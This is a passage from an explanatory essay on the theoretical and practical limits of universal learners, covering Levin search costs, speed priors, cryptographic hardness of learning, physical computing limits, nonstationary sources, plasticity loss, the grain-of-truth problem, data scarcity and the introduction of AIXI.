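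Legg also proves that every consistent formal system has a limit, m. If n is larger than m, nobody can prove within the system that any particular predictor learns all sequences of up to n bits. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, then print the predictor named in it. The search program and the number n would then be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the fact that any such predictor needs at least about n bits. Legg estimates that m would be around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

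Legg concludes that mathematics cannot be used to discover extremely powerful prediction algorithms and that their development must at some point become mainly experimental. This conclusion is broader than the theorem supports. The theorem rules out proofs that a predictor learns *all* sequences up to a certain complexity, including those that are practically impossible to compute. It doesn't rule out guarantees for sequences that a program can generate within a time limit, and Legg's own short program has such a guarantee.

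### A ceiling for every program, but no last ceiling

Laplace's rule never learns the sequence 010101…, but a slightly larger predictor can. This predictor gives half its starting weight to Laplace's rule and half to a program that prints 010101…. It soon assigns a probability close to 1 to each symbol in that sequence. On any other sequence, its total loss is at most 1 bit more than that of Laplace's rule, because the rule starts with half the weight.

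Putnam's construction works on the combined predictor too. Its opening forecast gives 0 a probability of 75%, so we write 1. The alternating program gave 1 a probability of zero, so it loses all its weight and only Laplace's rule remains. Continuing the construction produces a new defeating sequence, 10 followed by 010101…. Another predictor could include this sequence with a similar penalty, but it would have a defeating sequence of its own.

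The same step works for any computable learner. Computing its defeating sequence takes only slightly more work than running the learner, because flipping a bit takes little computation. A learner with a little more computing time can therefore include that sequence among its hypotheses. No single program learns every computable sequence, even though each sequence is learned by at least one program, the one that simply prints it.

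Premise 2, that a universal learner gives every computable regularity some weight from the start, is therefore false of every learner that a computer can run. For each one, there are sequences on which it permanently stops improving above the noise floor. The argument then supports only a weaker conclusion, that no program's limit is shared by all the others. How much these failures matter for a particular learner depends on the data it meets. Nature may never produce a sequence that defeats it, but an opponent with a copy of the learner could easily produce one.

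A program that keeps enlarging its own search still has a defeating sequence. Suppose it doubles its search time after every symbol and regularly adds the defeating sequence of its current version to its hypotheses. It will learn many sequences that its early versions could not, but the whole process, including every planned enlargement, is still one program. Another program can run it, wait for each forecast and write the symbol that was given the lower probability. The same applies to a program that rewrites its own code, as long as its original code and the data determine every rewrite. If a person outside the program adds new hypotheses by hand, the program's defeating sequence may no longer defeat the two together. But if a program could also reproduce the person's choices, the two would amount to a single program with its own defeating sequence.

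## What the search costs when computing power is limited

Even if a learner never encounters a sequence that defeats it, it still has to find the right program among its hypotheses, and the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of length. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't account for the computation this search takes, because the universal predictor weighs all programs at once. A real system has to try them in some order and abandon some before they finish.

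### Levin search

The standard method is *Levin search*, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. It suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as finding a program that prints a given string. In the version Solomonoff describes, every candidate has a prior probability p, such as 2^(−L) for a program of L bits. The search then takes three steps.

1. Choose a small time limit, T.
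2. Test every candidate, but stop each test after p × T seconds.
3. If no candidate passes, double T and go back to step 2.

Suppose candidate A has a probability of 1/2 and runs forever, B has a probability of 1/4 and fails after 3 seconds, and C has a probability of 1/8 and passes after 0.8 seconds. When T is 1 second, the candidates get 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 seconds respectively. C's share first exceeds 0.8 seconds when T reaches 8 seconds, and by then the search has taken about 13 seconds in all. A search that tested the candidates in order with no time limit would run A forever and never reach C.

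A round takes at most T seconds because the candidates' probabilities add up to at most 1. A solution with probability p that takes t seconds to test passes as soon as T exceeds t/p, and doubling T overshoots this value by at most a factor of two. The earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so the whole search takes less than 4t/p seconds if each round restarts the candidates. If each round resumes them where they stopped, the search takes less than 2t/p, which is the figure Solomonoff gives. Running all the candidates side by side reduces the time to t/p, but the computer then has to keep every unfinished candidate in memory.

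Solomonoff thought it likely that no other method with the same prior knowledge and hardware would find a given solution faster. However, the search needs a quick test for solutions. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy points out that, by Rice's theorem, no test can tell whether an arbitrary program has a property such as being very intelligent. The search can check whether a program prints the right string, but not whether it would do well at everything.

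### Faster computers and better priors

Solomonoff gives an example in which a test takes a millionth of a second and the solution has a prior probability of 10^(−16), roughly that of a 53-bit program. The search takes about 10^10 seconds, or 317 years. A computer a million times as fast would need less than three hours. But each extra bit doubles the search time, and 2^20 is about a million, so a solution 20 bits longer would take the faster computer about 317 years.

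The table gives the value of t/p for programs of different lengths.

| Program length | A million tests a second | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 13 days | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 38 billion years | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 40 million billion years | 40 billion years |

Each doubling of computing power lets the search reach programs one bit longer. The search has no maximum program length, but if the next useful program is 60 bits longer than the last, performance won't improve until computing power has doubled 60 times.

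The data a learner needs grow in proportion to the description length, while the search time grows exponentially. In the earlier example, the program for the digits of π was 200 bits longer than the fair-coin program, and about 200 digits were enough to favour it. Finding it by Levin search would take more than 2^200 tests, or about 10^60.

A better prior shortens the search much more than a faster computer does. If the learner's language could express the solution to Solomonoff's example in half as many bits, the solution's probability would rise from 10^(−16) to 10^(−8), and the search would take 100 seconds instead of 317 years. With a third as many bits, it would take about 0.2 seconds. Solomonoff guessed that compression by a factor of two or three was realistic. A text compressor had shrunk a 71-kilobyte file of program code by a factor of 6.33, but much of that came from abbreviating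 long function names, which doesn't help a search.

Solomonoff's updates after each solved problem serve this purpose by giving parts of old solutions short codes. He called t/p the "conceptual jump size" of a problem and wanted teachers to arrange problems so that each jump is small. Suppose a 40-bit solution consists of two 20-bit parts. At a million tests a second, finding it in one jump takes about 13 days. If two easier problems teach the parts first, finding each part takes about a second, and combining them may then require only a few more bits.

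*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports an experiment with the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, a system of this kind. The system first learned to print any number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it reused parts of that solution to find a general program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The program solved every version up to 30 disks, the largest of which takes more than a billion moves. This is good evidence that earlier solutions can shorten a search, but the experimenters had chosen two related tasks and supplied a programming language with instructions for recursion, which both tasks need.

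No prior can shorten every search. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than a million programs can have a probability of one in a million or higher, and making some programs more likely makes others less likely. Experience helps to the extent that new problems resemble old ones.

### Optimal algorithms with enormous constants

Levin search multiplies the running time of the best program by 1/p. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that avoids this factor. It starts with any program or exact specification for a task and runs three processes at the same time:

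- One process, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same results and stays within a stated time bound.
- Another, also with 10%, calculates those time bounds for the current input.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound found so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on.

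For every program p that has such a proof, the algorithm's running time on an input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × b(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time bound for p and b(x) is the time needed to calculate it. The numbers d and c depend on p but not on the input. Nobody has to know the program or the proof in advance. For example, nobody knows whether two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n² log n steps. If a provably correct method exists, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices.

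"Large enough" can mean extremely large, because Hutter's bound on c is proportional to 2^l, where l is the length of the proof in bits. The algorithm may have to check every shorter proof first. For a proof of 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the bound exceeds 10^300 steps. The algorithm can avoid repeating the search by saving its progress, but completing a search that long even once is impossible. Hutter called the constants "tremendous" but hoped that better theorem provers would reduce them. Schmidhuber suggests that such results may be academic exercises showing that ignoring constants can make a theorem irrelevant in practice.

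AIXItl, a computable version of Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, has the same problem. AIXI predicts with the universal prior and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, and its definition ignores the computation this takes. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, where an ideal agent that knows the distances names the shortest route immediately because its definition includes a complete search.

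AIXItl considers only policies (programs that choose actions) that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Before it starts, it searches for proofs that a policy never overestimates its own future reward. In every cycle, it then runs all the policies for which it found such a proof and follows the one with the highest estimate. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, each cycle takes time proportional to 2^l × t, and the time for the initial proof search grows exponentially with the maximum proof length.

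Ideally, an agent with t steps per action would do at least as well as every other agent with t steps. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* says that such an agent might not exist, and allows the agent a constant multiple of t steps instead. The constant is 2^l, where l is the maximum policy length in bits, so for policies of up to one kilobyte it is about 10^2,408.

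### The speed prior

Schmidhuber's *speed prior* includes computing time in the prior. He argues that if a machine generated the data, it probably had limited resources too, so data that take a long time to compute should have low prior probability. He postulates that the combined prior probability of all data that no method can compute within time t is at most a constant divided by t.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies this prior and introduces a variant. In the variant, a program of L bits that takes t steps to print the data has a weight of 2^(−L)/t, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program's length. This weight is the inverse of t/p, the time Levin search takes to find the program, where p = 2^(−L).

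Filan and colleagues prove guarantees for sources that a program can compute in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps needed for n symbols of data grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If such a source is deterministic, the number of mistakes after n symbols grows no faster than log n for both priors. This is weaker than the fixed limit in Solomonoff's theorem, but a logarithm grows very slowly. The variant also has a guarantee for noisy sources. They could not prove one for Schmidhuber's original and suspect that it does not hold.

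Both priors are computable, but neither is computable in polynomial time. If one were, Putnam's construction would produce, in polynomial time, a sequence that defeats the prior, even though the prior is guaranteed to learn that sequence. Filan and colleagues also discuss an earlier predictor by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time. Its user must choose a time limit for the sources in advance, and whatever the limit, it will fail to predict some sources just beyond it.

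With Schmidhuber's prior, if a program can compute a sequence in polynomial time, the forecasts for that sequence can also be calculated in polynomial time. But the running time of the calculation in the proof includes a factor of 2^(2L), where L is the length of the program that generates the sequence. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10^60, which makes the calculation impractical. The time still counts as polynomial because the factor does not grow with the data.

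### A short program that no feasible learner can find

In the cases so far, a better prior could shorten the search. Cryptography supplies patterns for which it can't.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer output that looks like coin tosses. The generator in JAX, a software library for numerical computing, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and the formal definition, which requires that no polynomial-time test can distinguish the output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator meets this definition exactly when no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit of its output noticeably better than chance.

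Suppose the code for such a generator takes 5,000 bits and its secret seed takes 256. The universal predictor loses at most about 5,256 bits in total, however long the output, while a feasible learner loses about 1 bit on every symbol. After a billion symbols, the feasible learner has lost about a billion bits and has not improved, although the noise floor is zero.

Knowing the generator's code doesn't help, because the learner still needs the seed. If coin tosses determined the seed, no prior does better on average than one that gives each of the 2^256 possible seeds the same probability. With a good generator, a guess with 255 of the 256 bits right produces output as useless as that of any other wrong guess, so the learner can't approach the seed by small improvements either.

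Choosing which data to look at doesn't solve the problem. In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1986), Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn any pseudorandom generator into a function whose values look random. The generator expands a seed to twice its length, and the first bit of the function's input selects the left or right half as the next seed. This repeats for each remaining bit, and the last half selected is the function's value. Even if a learner chooses the inputs, no feasible test can distinguish the function's values from random ones.

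Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant applied similar reasoning to ordinary classes of patterns in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first published in 1989. One such class is finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string and move between a fixed number of states. Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient method for learning every small automaton from random examples, even to an accuracy only slightly better than guessing, would disprove widely used cryptographic assumptions, such as the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. The result concerns the automata that are hardest to learn, and many others are easy.

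All of this depends on unproven assumptions. Pseudorandom generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and proving that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP. The definition also concerns what happens as seeds get longer. For a particular generator with a 256-bit seed, the evidence is that cryptographers have looked for a much faster attack without finding one.

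As with premise 1, a defender of the argument can retreat to the weaker claim that the learner does as well as any feasible rival with the same information. I think that claim is right, but it gives up the claim that more search will bring a real learner to the noise floor. No feasible test on the data could show whether a flat loss curve at 1 bit per symbol came from a fair coin or from a secure pseudorandom generator.

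### Noise that depends on the learner

Description length does not measure this difficulty. A million bits from the generator can be described in about 5,256 bits, which suggests a highly regular string, yet a learner with limited computing power finds no pattern in it. Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer with limited computing time.

*Epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It is the length of the program that has the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss, among all programs that can calculate the probability of the data within a time limit. That program's expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to the observer. Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because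 a very short program predicts them as well as any other. The string 010101… has little of either.

Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output is almost indistinguishable from coin tosses on this measure. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, a polynomial-time observer sees nearly a million bits of noise and almost no structure. For other data, they expect that more computing power will typically increase the epiplexity (the structure the observer sees) and reduce the entropy (the noise). A learner's practical noise floor can therefore fall even though the source has not changed.

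They also trained language models on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that all change simultaneously by a fixed rule. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. The models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. They quickly learned rule 15, which produces a repetitive pattern. They kept improving on rule 54, which mixes order and disorder, as the computing budget grew, but they made no progress on rule 30.

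Rule 30 is one of 256 rules, so specifying it takes only 8 bits, and applying a rule to 64 cells for 48 steps takes only 3,072 cell updates. A program that tried all 256 rules would find the right one almost immediately. The experiment therefore shows that these models, trained in this way, could not find a very simple program that a different learner could find. The failure on a secret seed is different, because no feasible learner should be able to predict the output of a good pseudorandom generator.

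Another of their experiments ran rule 30 for only eight steps. The models learned to predict the later row from the earlier one about as well as possible, but when they predicted the earlier row from the later one, their loss stayed above the theoretical minimum. Finzi and colleagues note that people believe rule 30 is hard to reverse, though it is not a standard cryptographic function.

### Physical limits

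Physics limits the energy, speed and memory available to any search. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at room temperature. A search that erased one bit for each of 2^256 seeds would release about 3 × 10^56 joules, roughly the energy in the mass of two billion Suns. This minimum applies only to operations that lose information, however. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any computation with reversible operations, which don't have to release this heat.

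Even reversible operations have a speed limit. A theorem in quantum mechanics gives the minimum energy a system needs to move from one distinguishable state to another in a given time. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd uses it to calculate that a computer using all the energy in one kilogram of matter could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among many processors does not change this maximum. Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed similar limits, but Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the relation between energy and time.

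Trying all 2^256 seeds at Lloyd's rate, with one operation per seed, would take about 2 × 10^26 seconds, nearly 500 million times the age of the universe. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would take about 10^59 seconds. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity further lowers the limit for a one-kilogram computer, by a factor of a thousand if it works in parallel and a billion if it performs one operation after another.

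Memory is also finite. Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits how many bits a region of a given size and energy can hold. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 10^42 bits, but the paper on gravitational limits uses a much lower estimate of about 10^31 for Lloyd's computer. 10^31 bits is not enough to store every 100-bit program, so the fastest version of Levin search, which keeps all its unfinished candidates in memory, would run out of space before it reached programs of that length.

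Despite these figures, some imaginable machines could find a 256-bit seed. At Lloyd's rate, a computer with about a ten-thousandth of the Moon's mass could try all the seeds in a year. A quantum computer using Grover's algorithm would need only about 2^128 tries, the square root of the number of seeds. But doubling the seed's length to 512 bits would cancel that advantage and add only 32 bytes to the description of the source.

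In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same kind of limit to the universe as a whole. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) cites his estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 operations so far. That is slightly less than 2^399, so an unaided search that tested one program with each operation would have reached a length of about 50 bytes. People routinely write programs thousands of times longer, but only because they don't search blindly.

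## Sources that change and data that run out

A search can find the right program only if the data point to it, and sources may change or stop supplying new evidence. Although the argument assumes one fixed description, Solomonoff's theorem does not require the world to stay the same while the system learns.

A source is *stationary* if its statistical properties do not change over time. The bent coin is stationary, but daily temperatures are not, because July differs from January. The theorem requires only that the source be computable, so the universal predictor can also learn how a source changes if a program can describe the change. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, contrast this with standard machine learning frameworks, which often assume stationarity. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the universal predictor's forecasts converge for any distance ahead, so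 it can learn to expect changes long in advance.

### A coin that switches

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time for 1,000 tosses, then 30% of the time for the next 1,000, and keeps alternating. The noise floor is still 0.88 bits a toss, because both biases are equally predictable.

Laplace's rule uses only the counts of heads and tails, which are about equal over each full cycle. Its forecast therefore settles near 50%, and it loses about 1 bit per toss. This is 0.12 bits per toss above the minimum, and the gap doesn't shrink with more tosses. Over a million tosses, the excess adds up to about 119,000 bits.

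The universal predictor has the schedule among its hypotheses. Suppose, again with invented lengths, that the constant coin takes 20 bits to describe and the schedule takes 40. For the first 1,000 tosses, the two programs make identical forecasts, so the shorter one keeps its greater weight. After the switch, the constant-coin program loses about 1.37 bits a toss and the schedule program only 0.88, so the schedule program makes up the 20-bit difference in length in about 41 tosses. A program that switches only once fits the data as well as the schedule program until toss 2,000, after which the data distinguish the two. However long the coin keeps alternating, the universal predictor's total loss is at most 40 bits more than that of a predictor given the schedule from the start.

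If the switches instead come at random, with a chance of one in 1,000 on every toss, a program can still compute the probabilities, so the theorem still applies. But the informed predictor does worse, because the rule no longer gives the times of the switches. Each toss after a switch supplies about half a bit of evidence that the bias has changed, and the predictor starts from odds of about 1,000 to 1 against a switch on any given toss. It therefore needs roughly 20 tosses to reverse its forecast, and it loses extra bits on most of them.

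Even the best predictor loses roughly 7 or 8 bits more per switch than one that is told when the switches happen. Stating the switch times takes about 11.4 bits per switch on average, but the exact moment can never be determined from the tosses. About 4 bits of uncertainty typically remain, and these don't add to the predictor's loss. The noise floor therefore rises from 0.881 to about 0.889 bits a toss, and no amount of learning can remove this increase.

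The switches need not follow any rule. On every sequence, Sterkenburg's bound compares the universal predictor with other predictors, including a short program that puts the chance of a switch at about 1 in 1,000 per toss. However the switch times are chosen, this program's loss exceeds that of a predictor given those times by at most about 10 bits per switch plus 1.4 bits per 1,000 tosses. The universal predictor's loss is at most the program's loss plus the program's length in bits.

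Conversely, a stationary source can fall outside the theorem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows this with the coin whose bias no program can compute. The universal predictor's total extra loss on this coin has no fixed limit and can grow by up to about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles.

### Where stationarity does matter

Some other methods need a stationary source. Lempel–Ziv compression, which underlies ZIP files and GIF images, replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. According to the usual theorem, the compressed length per symbol approaches the lowest possible average if the source is stationary and ergodic, meaning that one long run shows all its typical behaviour. Consider a coin whose bias switches between blocks that double in length, from 1,000 tosses to 2,000 and then 4,000. Its overall share of heads keeps swinging between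 about 43% and 57%. The theorem doesn't cover this coin, but a short program describes it and the universal predictor learns it.

How well a learner with little memory predicts also depends on how fast the source changes. A predictor that applies Laplace's rule to only the last 100 tosses of the coin that switches every 1,000 follows each change after a delay and stays about 0.02 bits a toss above the floor. A shorter window reacts faster but estimates the bias less accurately, and no window length does much better than 100. A learner that can count to 2,000, which takes 11 bits of memory, could follow the schedule exactly, but a long and irregular enough schedule would not fit in any fixed memory.

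Extending a past learning curve also assumes stationarity, since it assumes that the future will resemble the part of the curve already drawn. Over the first 1,000 tosses, the universal predictor's loss falls to about 0.88 bits and flattens. Anyone who extends that curve will expect 0.88 at toss 1,010, but the actual average there is about 1.37. The predictor then recovers within a few dozen tosses.

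### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The universal predictor never loses its ability to learn, because every program that fits the data keeps a positive weight. Neural networks lack this guarantee. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained standard networks on long series of tasks and found that the networks gradually became worse at learning new ones. This differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it learned earlier.

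One experiment used 1,000 classes of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The classes form about half a million possible pairs, and later tasks are no harder than earlier ones on average. The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, the simplest kind, or worse.

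In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The third used a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk. When the experimenters changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, a standard algorithm did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. It also failed when the friction stayed constant. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the robot failed in every episode. Even in a fixed environment, the data the robot learns from can change as its behaviour changes.

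Dohare and colleagues also found that a penalty on large connection weights let the image network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Their own method, continual backpropagation, worked best on those tasks. At each step, it resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values like those used at the start of training. Loss of plasticity is therefore a fault of particular training methods, and the plateau it causes is not evidence about the data.

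*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most experiments on plasticity loss switch abruptly from task to task. On four benchmarks, networks kept their plasticity far longer when the tasks changed gradually.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese never entered the main training.

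Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models, but only after the seventh for the model with 83 million parameters. Before declining, the largest model's score improved by more than 1.5%, because knowing other languages helped. Larger models began to decline later, but the delay grew less than in proportion to their size, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect that size alone will delay the problem without preventing it. They also found the problem in stationary training, where the languages were mixed together.

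The largest models today have over a thousand times as many parameters, so applying this trend to them requires a long extrapolation. Developers also usually freeze a model's weights before release and train a new one later. Loss of plasticity matters more for a system meant to keep learning indefinitely, which is the kind the argument is about.

### Sources that contain other learners

A source may also change because something in it is learning about the learner. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ, so each benefits from predicting the other. If each player runs a program that simulates the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither program finishes.

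The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this difficulty in 1993. In their model, each player begins with a weighted list of strategies the others might follow and updates the weights during play. Players learn to predict one another if their lists give some weight, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who use that class as their list.

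The universal predictor's list fails this test because it contains only sources that some program can at least approximate from below. That excludes an opponent who uses the predictor's forecasts to play perfectly. Genewein and colleagues note the same gap in AIXI, which can't represent another AIXI in its environment. Restricting everyone to computable strategies doesn't help, because for any computable learner, Putnam's construction produces a computable opponent that the learner cannot predict.

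Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published the first solution for a large class in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). It uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to show heads than tails, then shows the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold, here 50%. If it answers "heads" half the time, the program shows heads half the time, and there is no contradiction.

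Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) completed the solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their class contains every computable strategy, as well as the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the class possible. In a known game that repeats forever, such players come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by changing only their own strategy. Players who don't know the game, or even that they have opponents, can also reach an approximate equilibrium if they explore by repeatedly choosing a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acting on it for a while.

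Earlier theorems had suggested that no solution existed. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that every randomised strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that it imitates with at least some minimum probability at every step. Wyeth and colleagues use a diagonal argument to show that their class violates this assumption. The class includes a strategy that, at step t, consults the oracle about the t-th program and does the opposite, so it differs from every deterministic strategy at some step.

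Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so the solution is too. This shows that it is logically possible for equals to predict one another, but a real player still has to act by a deadline. The solution also requires all players to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though easier for an agent predicting itself or, more speculatively, for people who share a culture.

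In matching pennies, the players stop improving because both have learned to play well. If they care mainly about the next round, both end up showing heads about half the time, so each loses about 1 bit on every forecast and wins half the games. Improving both players doesn't change this, and one can do better only if the other plays imperfectly.

### A world bigger than the learner

The environment may be too large for the agent to learn fully. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the *big world hypothesis*, which is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes from this that the agent must keep deciding what to remember and what to forget. The world can then appear to change even when it follows a fixed rule. For example, a driver who can remember only ten streets keeps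 finding unfamiliar ones, even though the map of the city stays the same.

Researchers have usually modelled this by explicitly limiting the agent's capacity. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) objects that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to measure, and instead places the agent inside the environment. The environment must have more capacity than anything it contains, so the agent remains too small however much it grows. Because it cannot settle on a final solution, it has to keep adapting.

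*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this view with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained on enough simulated worlds should be able to handle the real one without further learning.

The two views conflict less if we separate the world's rules from its current state. The rules of chess fit on a page, but you can't work out from them where the pieces are in a particular game. Similarly, an agent might learn rules that never change and still be able to store only a tiny part of the world's state. It would never run out of things to learn, which supports the claim that there is no final ceiling. But its error would never fall to the noise floor of a predictor that knew everything about the source, because it could not store the necessary information.

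### How much the data can teach

A learner cannot recover more bits of information about an unknown rule than its data contain, however much computing power it has. Suppose a source forever repeats a list of 1,000 fair coin tosses. A learner needs 1,000 symbols to know the whole list. If the source also flips each symbol 30% of the time, each symbol carries only about 0.12 bits about the list, and the learner needs at least 8,400 symbols.

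Computing power helps when the data already determine the answer and the learner has yet to work it out, as with the digits of π, but it can't replace missing evidence. A million tosses of one coin give no information about the bias of an unrelated coin.

For language models, the most discussed shortage is of human-written text. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The collection that the multilingual experiment drew its text from has 6.3 trillion tokens.

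The estimate implies a limit on how much a learner can extract from existing text. The models in that experiment used a vocabulary of 151,680 tokens, so each token carries at most 17.2 bits, and 300 trillion tokens carry at most 5 × 10^15 bits, or about 650 terabytes. The true figure is far lower because much of any text is predictable from the rest, but it still leaves room for rules much longer than any program people have written. Training methods that need ever more text will run short long before any learner has extracted everything the existing text contains.

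### Training on generated data

Models can produce unlimited text, but a model's output carries no information about the world beyond what the model already had. Repeated training on that output can even lose information. Suppose a program estimates the bent coin's bias from 100 real tosses, simulates 100 tosses using that estimate, re-estimates the bias from those alone, and keeps repeating the last two steps. Random errors accumulate until all 100 simulated tosses land on the same side, and from then on the program predicts only that side. On average, the variance of the simulated coin, which measures how unpredictable it is, falls by 1% per generation, and less than 1% of the original variance remains after 500 generations.

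Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of degeneration in language models and other generative models in 2024. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that models can avoid it by keeping the real data and adding each new generation's output to it. If the coin program does this, its typical error never exceeds about 0.06, however many generations it runs, but it also can't learn more about the coin than it could from the first 100 tosses.

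Generated data can teach a model something new if another process supplies information or does useful computation. A proof checker can pick out the correct proofs from thousands of attempts, and a game's rules can determine who won. Genewein and colleagues describe several such sources, including simulations, interaction with users and extra computing time spent improving a model's answers. They report that artificial practice tasks are already a major part of training, and they think the shortage of data might slow progress without stopping it.

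I think this is most plausible for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers. It is less plausible for questions whose answers depend on facts nobody has measured. A simulator of the human body contains only what its builders knew and what follows from that, so finding out whether a new drug works still requires testing it on patients and waiting for them to respond.

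## Acting in the world, and whether intelligence scores have a maximum

Solomonoff's theorem covers only learners that observe without acting, so it does not cover a learner that tests a drug on patients. Legg's examples of prediction without action are forecasting how the planets move across the sky, and forecasting the stock market if the forecaster is not rich enough to influence it. A chess player, by contrast, changes the position with every move.

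A learner that acts sees only the results of what it tries. A doctor who gives a patient one drug never finds out how that patient would have responded to another. Some actions also can't be undone, so the learner may lose the chance to use what it has just learned.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to extend Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. In each cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, a number that measures success. A chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the action in one line:

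aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that would print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ if it received the actions a₁ … aₘ, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. This sum is the universal prior again, applied to worlds that respond to actions. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last cycle, m. Each of the other sums averages over what the agent might observe in one cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for a cycle. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest value.

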